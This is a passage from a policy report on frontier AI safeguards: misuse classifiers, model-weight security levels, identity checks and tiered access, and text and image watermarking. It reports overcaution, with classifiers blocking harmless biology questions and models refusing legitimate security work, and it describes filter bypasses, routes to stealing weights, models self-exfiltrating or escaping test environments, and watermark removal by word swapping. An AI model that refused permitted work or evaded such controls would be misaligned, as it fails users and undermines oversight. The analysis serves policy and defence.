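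Cost also gave companies a reason to drop their classifiers. Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company could save money by dropping its own and hoping that the others kept theirs. He wrote that nothing obliged companies to keep using classifiers.

The filters also hinder legitimate research. OpenAI's agent is supposed to withhold detailed, practical help on any research that could be used to make a weapon, even if the goal is a vaccine. Its testers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, flagged 25 cases in which it had been needlessly cautious. In an Anthropic experiment, retraining a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions it blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. A refusal rate of 0.05% across all users is therefore compatible with a high rate among biologists.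 Both companies have responded by letting vetted researchers work with fewer restrictions.

Secrecy has slowed the comparison of classifiers more than their adoption. Some secrecy is justified, because attacks were easier to find when OpenAI let the British institute read its policy text and the monitor's reasoning. But a company can publish an error rate without publishing its rules, as OpenAI did. Google DeepMind protected nobody by not saying whether its classifiers block anything.

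### Could a regulator expect one?

The EU Code comes closest to naming classifiers. Its safety chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as examples of safety mitigations, but does not require filtering. Whatever mitigations a company chooses must withstand jailbreaking. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their mitigations for catastrophic risks, but lets them choose which to use. A company that had promised classifiers in its framework would have to revise the framework before switching them off, so Amodei's complaint is slightly less true in California.

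A regulator could still treat a classifier as good practice when a developer runs a model on its own computers and believes the model may have crossed a biological threshold. Four leading developers in that position reported having one. Under Learned Hand's formula, not having one would be hard to defend, because a classifier now adds at most a few per cent to the cost of inference, by Anthropic's figures, and the loss could run to millions of lives. A developer without a classifier could argue that its model is too weak to matter, or that it has a better safeguard.

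Regulators would find it harder to specify how well a classifier must work than to require one, because companies test against different questions, count success differently and mostly don't publish what their classifiers miss. A regulator that asked only whether a classifier exists would have to treat xAI's unexplained "filters" the same as Anthropic's classifiers.

### The dates

This section counts months from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its classifiers. Companies had already used general content filters for years, so the dates apply only to dedicated classifiers against biological and chemical weapons.

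| Milestone | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | May 2025 | 0 |
| Joint pledge | None that names classifiers | – |
| Majority use | Not established; four of nine by August 2025, five if Meta's policy counts | 3 at the earliest |
| Official code | 10 July 2025, EU Code, as an example only | 2 |
| Law enacted | None that names classifiers | – |
| Duty in force | None that names classifiers | – |

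Each interval would be four months longer if measured from the January 2025 paper. Even then, four developers had adopted dedicated filters within seven months of the first detailed public description.

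## Security of model weights

Stolen weights, like openly released ones, can be run without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or identity checks. The developer cannot patch or recall the stolen copy, which is also cheap to run. RAND (2024) put the reported training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

A copy of a model's weights keeps the safeguards trained into it, but they are fragile. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make it forget harmful knowledge.

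RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so neither leak required a break-in.

### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave companies and governments a shared scale for discussing weight security. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to planting a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

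| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
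| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The scale does not cover insider threats until SL3, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. Requiring two people to approve access addresses part of that risk, because an attacker who bribes, threatens or impersonates one employee still can't reach the weights.

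Limits on outgoing data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, an attacker cannot steal more than that, however they got in. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte model through that channel would take at least 200 days, which gives the company time to notice.

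A popular service also has to send its users a lot of legitimate text. The paper proposes compressing this text, which generally shrinks more than weights do, so that the company can set a tighter limit on outgoing data. In its strictest design, the most capable model gives only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether they would severely disrupt normal use. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that claims SL3 is therefore judging which attackers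 it could stop, and completing the list would not prove that judgment right.

### What the developers claim

In the White House commitments, the companies promised to protect unreleased weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and restricted access, but they did not specify a level of protection. Anthropic gave one of the more detailed accounts of its protections in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 security standard alongside the classifiers. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, restrictions on which software staff devices could run, and preliminary limits on outgoing data.

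The four developers that had acknowledged possible biological dangers by August 2025 also had to explain why extremists could not simply steal the model. AI Lab Watch compared their explanations:

| Developer | Its claim | AI Lab Watch's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected" against most attackers, including organised crime and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of many insiders is dubious |
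| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized"; no attackers named | A guess: slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2, as its own framework recommended | Credible, but too weak for current models |
| xAI | Able to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible, and xAI gave no justification |

None of the four companies claimed SL3 or SL4 by name. Google DeepMind claimed a modest level on RAND's scale, and the critic found its claim the most believable. Anthropic and xAI described attackers who mostly belong in the SL3 class, but did not name that level.

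The criticism of Anthropic's insider exclusion seems right. The company's standard did not cover threats from people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Many outside attackers would start by hacking such a person's account, so the exclusion also weakens the defence against outsiders. RAND put insiders and criminal syndicates in the same class, so Anthropic's standard as written covered only part of SL3.

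The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 conference talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, was more optimistic about the industry and estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is an informed guess, as the speaker said it was "not publicly stated anywhere".

Companies had made only limited plans for stronger protection. In 2025 Google DeepMind's plan went no higher than SL4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI's documents did not discuss future security. Only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from state attackers. AI Lab Watch predicted that companies would probably abandon such plans because of the cost, and within about six months Anthropic had turned its aim into a recommendation for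 the whole industry.

### The EU's security goal

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and near-future capabilities. This is close to RAND's SL3 class, but neither the security commitment nor its appendix mentions RAND or gives an SL number.

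The Code refers to RAND in Measure 7.3, which governs the report that a company sends to the AI Office. The company must explain how its protections meet its goal, including how far they align with international standards or "other relevant guidance", and the Code gives the RAND report as an example of such guidance. The Code therefore does not require SL3, and a company could follow a different standard and still comply fully.

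Appendix 4 lists the protections themselves. They come from several rungs of RAND's ladder:

- Multi-factor login, strong passwords and a separate guest network are SL1 or SL2 measures.
- The Code asks for a register of every device that stores weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and a check at least every six months of who has access. It also requires encryption of at least 256-bit strength.
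- Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield the weights while the model runs, belongs to SL4 on RAND's scale. The Code asks for it "as appropriate".
- Integrity tests for staff are also an SL4 measure, and the Code includes them.

The list omits approval by more than one person, which RAND includes at SL3. A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the choice to the AI Office. It can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. A company needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge that.

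Anthropic's exclusion of many insiders seems hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires a signatory's Security Goal to include insider threats. Anthropic's separate compliance framework may set a wider goal.

The Code also treats the model as a possible insider. Signatories must isolate models to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out. This provision has seemed less speculative since the summer of 2026, although the published accounts describe agents that escaped from test environments, not models that copied out their own weights.

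California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum level of protection.

### Does secrecy explain the low scores?

Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared mention weight security, but some of these passages are hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's promise, based on RAND's recommendations, to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. It gave the developer zero for measurable security thresholds because the promise contained no quantities.

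In Wang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 16 White House signatories showed no evidence that they were keeping their pledges to secure model weights. The study used three yes-or-no tests: whether a company showed that it had cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who could reach the weights. The average score was 17%, which implies that the other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) passed about eight of their 15 tests between them.

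Some of the zeros mean little because the signatories included companies that mostly don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues thought the pledge suited those companies badly. Meta, which also scored zero, does develop frontier models. It has published the weights of many of them, but the pledge concerned unreleased weights.

A well-protected company may choose not to discuss its protections, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence also ends in December 2024, five months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

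The tests did not ask for detailed security plans. A thief learns almost nothing from hearing that a company has an insider-threat programme, especially since RAND has published a list of what a well-defended company should have. Five companies disclosed something, apparently without thinking it dangerous. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold how a defence is configured, but a much weaker reason to withhold whether it exists. The low scores show that the public had little basis for believing security was good, though they can't prove it was poor.

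The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are secure. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Building something to audit against

Developers could get around the secrecy problem by showing the evidence to a trusted outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor could then confirm that a control works without revealing to attackers how it works.

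The auditor would still need a standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by the American think tank FAI, found existing standards useful but incomplete. They lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft, and they assume inspection points that don't exist in the fast connections between AI chips. Developers and data centre operators must either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

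The US government began to work on this in 2026. In July, Guo and Tomlinson published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), for the standards agency NIST. Tomlinson works at CAISI, the government body that tests models. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft analyses gaps and makes basic recommendations, so it is still some way from a test that a company could pass or fail.

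The agenda for NIST's (2026) workshop on the subject included a RAND researcher's talk, "RAND SL3 Standard", and a talk on a CAISI framework. An agreed SL3 standard would probably be the most useful of these projects in the short term, since developers' claims already cluster around that level.

Work on SL5 is further from current practice, but it has produced a first version of a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Lisa Thiergart, who presented the work at the NIST workshop, and five co-authors published version 0.1 of the standard in May 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) covers ten families of controls and notes where the government may ultimately have to help.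 A staff profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The team aims to chart a technical route to SL5 by 2028 so that developers have the option, but no developer has to adopt it.

### Why companies promised early

Protecting weights was easy to promise because companies already wanted to do it. The weights embody most of what they spend on training and would be valuable to competitors. The lower levels of security also consist largely of ordinary good cybersecurity practice, so the drafters of codes could borrow much of it. The early pledges left open the difficult question of which attackers a company had to stop.

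The company's interest and the public's diverge at higher security levels. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each additional layer costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. A company that loses its weights loses an asset, but if the thief uses them to attack a power grid, other people bear most of the loss. Learned Hand's formula would also include that loss, but a court can apply it only after the harm, and only if someone can trace the harm to the theft.

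Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost. SL4 reduces convenience and productivity much more. At SL5, staff might not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the service. A company that accepted these delays alone would have the same reason to worry about competitors as one that paused development alone.

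Guarding the weights also leaves the company's methods exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be very valuable. The top levels might involve restricting researchers' travel and communication. Few would like this, and some would presumably leave.

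Companies probably can't reach the highest level of security without a government's help. *AI Security Priorities* suggests isolated facilities at secure locations, with governments sharing the cost or guaranteeing purchases. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the National Security Agency involved in software security, since a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against states. Governments could write the standard into procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to insurers and investors. This seems the most promising way to give companies a financial reason to invest in security, because a company that spends heavily on it now has trouble proving that it did.

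### When the developer publishes the weights

Under the EU Code, a signatory must protect a model's weights until it publishes them or securely deletes them. A signatory that plans to release the weights must still meet this duty in full before publication, including by preventing an early leak.

The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. But Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, the duty to protect a typical frontier model ends within a year, when an open model overtakes it. The exemption could also cause trouble if a model is weaker overall than an open one but better at something dangerous, because the Code does not explain how to compare them.

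For these developers, the important security decision is whether to publish the weights at all. RAND thought this should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. The EU Code similarly requires safety measures to take a company's release strategy into account, and one example it gives is withholding the weights at first. A company could not properly escape the security duty by publishing a model with unacceptable risks.

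### The dates

Companies have always guarded their weights to some degree, and mostly in private, so the count starts with the public pledge of July 2023.

| Milestone | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | December 2024 at the latest | 17 at most |
| Joint pledge (White House) | July 2023 | 0 |
| Majority use | December 2025 at the latest, in published frameworks only | 29 at most |
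| Official code (EU Code) | 10 July 2025 | 24 |
| Law enacted (AI Act) | June 2024 | 11 |
| Duty in force (AI Act) | 2 August 2025 | 24 |

The date for first use is the end of the period Wang and colleagues studied, when five companies had published some evidence. The majority date has the weakest support in the table because, although five of the nine developers had promised weight security in their frameworks by then, their evidence of what they had built ranged from Anthropic's list of controls to an unexplained claim by xAI. California's requirement to describe the protections took effect on 1 January 2026, 29 months after the pledge.

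## Identity verification and tiered access

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses the model and with which filters. For years the large developers mostly gave all their customers the same filters. Classifiers made this harder to sustain, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from the program's owner as from an attacker, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the owner.

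Under tiered access, the public gets strict filters, and people who prove who they are, and sometimes what they do for a living, get fewer restrictions. Some business customers only have to show a passport to use certain models. Cybersecurity and biology researchers can apply to trusted programmes that relax the filters for them. Anthropic limited one especially capable model to organisations it chose itself.

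### An ID check for API customers

OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that the check would apply to certain future models on the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person must submit an original government ID and, if asked, a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences and residence permits, but not photocopies or digital IDs. Some products also require a business check, in which OpenAI may compare a company's documents with official registration or tax records. Each ID can verify only one organisation, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported at the launch, so a banned customer would find it harder to return under another company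 name.

A valid passport does not show what its holder plans to do. Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), also noted that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not their individual users, and argued that preventing misuse required profiling users as well.

### Getting into a trusted programme

When Anthropic activated its classifiers against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. It now runs a verification programme for life scientists.

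OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated ID checks, and later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

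An individual who wants to join goes through four steps:

1. The applicant pays for an eligible plan and registers a physical security key, a small login device whose secret nobody can copy.
2. The applicant shows a government ID and passes a know-your-customer check like those that banks use, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* described.
3. OpenAI reviews the application. It turns down anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region, and its support staff cannot overrule a refusal.
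4. An approved member switches Daybreak on, and may use it only on systems that they own or have permission to test.

Companies apply separately, through a form whose answers become part of their contract with OpenAI. By November 2026, OpenAI had the following levels of access:

| Approval | What it unlocks |
|---|---|
| None | All public models with the standard filters |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
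| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra; use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red plus approval for the model | GPT-6 Cyber, only from internet addresses on an approved list |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has restricted it more than Sol and Luna. Blue members can use Astra, but only with the same filters as the public.

Even with its outer filters switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse some tasks, such as testing attacks on systems in live use, so OpenAI trained a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often. OpenAI claimed that the specialised model completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

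Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program. A security practitioner writing in AppSec Santa (2026) learned of it when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused to help him understand a worm that was targeting Claude Code and referred him to the programme's application form.

The programme has had three tiers since 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic grants access to an organisation, whose administrator then assigns it to particular workspaces. Anthropic therefore relies on its customers to control which of their employees get the relaxed filters.

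### Monitoring and losing access

Approved users still face some filters, and the developer still monitors them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users of its Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is building a system that would monitor data stored on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement. This exception seems a weakness, since these customers have access to one of the company's most dangerous models.

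OpenAI withdraws access from individuals who turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. They must then verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these rules.

OpenAI also removed some Blue members after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and apologised for the disruption. It did not disclose how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed verification.

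### Mythos and its named partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

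In June Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many in power, water and healthcare, provided they first met its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack on just one could affect over 100 million people. It did not name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

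Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the initial partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is good evidence that the model helped defenders, but it does not show that keeping others out prevented any attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching the flaws. Early access helps less if the partners cannot patch the flaws before attackers get a similar model, which Anthropic expected to happen in six to 12 months.

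In June, Anthropic also moved from restricting a whole model to restricting only its less filtered version. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to trusted partners. Since October, members of Project Glasswing have been moving into the highest tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so the partner list is becoming a program that others can apply to join.

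### Government attempts to identify customers

The first American proposals for identity checks concerned access to computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Commerce still had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind its AI provisions.

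California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to ask what the computing power was for and be able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 did not include these requirements. Neither bill required developers to check who was using their finished models.

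On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. The government did not publish the order, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

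Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A check like OpenAI's would have helped only partly, because a driving licence does not prove citizenship.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

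Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for its order to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used this power to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

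The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, citing Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and malicious use and to coordinate with the government on releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic also added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

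Nationality was a poor way to sort these users, since the order barred a vetted defender in London but, by its terms, would not have barred a criminal in Ohio. The order also showed that a government may suddenly demand to know who a developer's users are, and that a developer that cannot identify them may have to cut off everyone.

### The other seven developers

Of the nine developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have well-documented trusted-access programmes. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental cybersecurity model, only to selected organisations for research. In its risk framework, xAI raised the possibility of reserving a future model's full abilities for trusted parties and government agencies, but this is not evidence of a working programme.

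Meta vetted researchers before giving them LLaMA's weights in 2023, but it could not recall the copy that leaked. Users of a hosted model never hold the weights, so the developer can still revoke their access.

Chinese rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, require providers to confirm users' real identities, for instance by mobile number, before letting them publish. This makes users traceable, but it does not give those with a demonstrated legitimate need access to riskier capabilities. There is no clear public record of a trusted-access programme at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

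### Who gets left out

Identity checks can exclude honest people for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer said that the system rejected him after he submitted his ID and a live selfie, and gave him no chance to retry. OpenAI says that people who fail can keep the access they already have. That is fair when the check is for an optional extra, but less reassuring when a company requires it for its newest models.

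A large security company can wait for an approval process and argue its case to an account manager, but a small foreign team may not be eligible. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Adding tiers and countries reduces the unfairness without changing who decides. An independent appeals process would help more, but neither company appears to offer one.

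Verification and tiered access also reduce users' privacy. Users hand over a passport and sometimes a selfie, and those with the strongest tools may also have to let the developer store their work for a month. The storage requirement may trouble security researchers more than the ID check, because they handle confidential flaws in other people's systems. Anthropic plans to run monitoring on customers' own computers in direct response to this concern.

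Criminals can also steal or buy identities. A physical key makes a verified account much harder to hijack, but it doesn't stop an applicant who uses a stolen passport or a trusted employee who turns dishonest. The developer has to rely on monitoring in those cases. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it turns away or how often verified accounts misuse its models, so outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work.

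Open models limit what vetting can achieve, as they do with classifiers. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was among the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report. Restricting access can therefore only delay the spread of such capabilities. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought that giving trusted teams a head start with Mythos Preview was "a reasonable trade-off" because the risks were credible. His view seems right for a model well ahead of the open ones, but the case for a head start weakens as they catch up.

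### Could a regulator expect it?

The EU Code comes closest to requiring tiered access. Its safety chapter lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, but signatories can choose others. No American state requires developers to verify users' identities before giving them access to a capable model.

A regulator could not yet reasonably expect ID checks for ordinary use of a chatbot. Most of the nine developers don't require them, and the burden would fall on hundreds of millions of people who pose no danger. But a developer that believes its model could do serious damage in cyberattacks or biology would struggle to justify giving unvetted users a version with weaker filters. Both companies with well-documented programmes vet users first, and under Learned Hand's formula the burden of doing so is small compared with the possible harm. The regulator would have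 more trouble deciding what counts as adequate vetting, because there are no published error rates to compare.

### The dates

Months run from April 2025, when OpenAI introduced its organisation check.

| Milestone | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First documented use | April 2025 | 0 |
| Joint pledge | None that names identity checks or tiered access | – |
| Majority use | Not reached; two of nine clearly, three if Google counts | – |
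| Official code | 10 July 2025, EU Code, as an example only | 3 |
| Law enacted | None in the US or EU | – |
| Duty in force | None in the US or EU; the directive of 12 June 2026 restricted access by nationality for 18 days | – |

China's real-name rules were written to hold people accountable for what they publish, and a developer can comply with them while giving every user the same model. Counting these rules would probably bring the number of developers that identify users to at least five, and would put the first legal duty to identify them more than two years before OpenAI's check.

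## Watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content

Marks on AI-generated content help people other than the developer find out that it came from a model, sometimes long after a user has copied it elsewhere. Developers mark content mainly by attaching signed metadata, a record inside the file that exposes tampering, or by embedding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. Software reads both kinds of mark, and a platform or publisher usually adds any visible label separately.

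### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The coalition had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*.

When an image generator makes a picture, the developer's software writes a record that names the tool and can also give the time and state that AI made the image. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The software signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the developer. Anyone with a C2PA reader can then check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches the hash. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its own signed entry, so the file builds up a history.

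The signer may be an AI developer, a software company or a camera maker, and the signature proves only that this party vouched for the record. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of the company's cameras would sign a picture containing an image from another source.

The metadata can be removed without breaking the cryptography. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting a file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. OpenAI adds uploading, downloading and sharing. The stripped file looks like any other file without credentials, so OpenAI also embeds Google's SynthID watermark in its images to keep some signal when the metadata is gone.

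### A watermark in the choice of words

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. The image version makes imperceptible changes to pixels, and the text version adjusts the model's choice of words. Google DeepMind described the text method in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of it.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. SynthID replaces the ordinary random draw with a small tournament:

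1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens (four of them in Google's paper) to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
2. The model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities.
3. A candidate with a score of 1 beats a candidate with a score of 0. If they tie, chance decides.

Google's full version has 30 knockout rounds, each with its own set of scores. Running them all would take about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the outcome directly from the probabilities. Since the scores change with every new context, no word gains a lasting advantage. In Anthropic's example, the model might continue "The weather today was cold and" with "overcast" in one text and "grey" in another, but the watermark won't make it write "sugary".

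The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes the scores and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because its author knew nothing of the key. In a simplified version with one round, the expected score of a watermarked token is:

expected score = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

Here C is the chance that the two draws produce the same token. If two words are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the expected score is 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability, C is about 0.98 and the score is about 0.505, almost no signal. This is why sums, exact facts and most code carry weak watermarks. For example, "Mathematica" is the only correct next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

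Short passages are hard to judge because chance affects the average more. In the one-round version, the typical random error in the average is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. For 25 tokens that is 0.1, not much less than the 0.125 rise that indicates a watermark. For 400 tokens it is 0.025, so the same rise is easy to detect. Real systems do better because they use more rounds, but short passages are still harder for them to judge.

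Replacing one token in a watermarked text spoils that token's score and the scores of the next four, because each score depends on the four tokens before it. If someone replaces a random 10% of tokens, the chance that a given token and its four predecessors all survive is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so roughly two-fifths of the scores become noise.

OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, also uses a secret key to influence word choice. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) reported OpenAI's published finding that detection accuracy fell from around 92% to 66% when someone swapped 10% of the words for synonyms. OpenAI also said that textGrain struggled with very short passages, mathematical answers and translated text.

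### Does it make the writing worse?

Google and Anthropic reported no loss of quality in their tests of text watermarking, which some critics argue must make text worse because it influences word choice. Google gave some Gemini users a watermarked model, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those of other users. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reported no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests.

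Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, summarised a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking. She said quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers.

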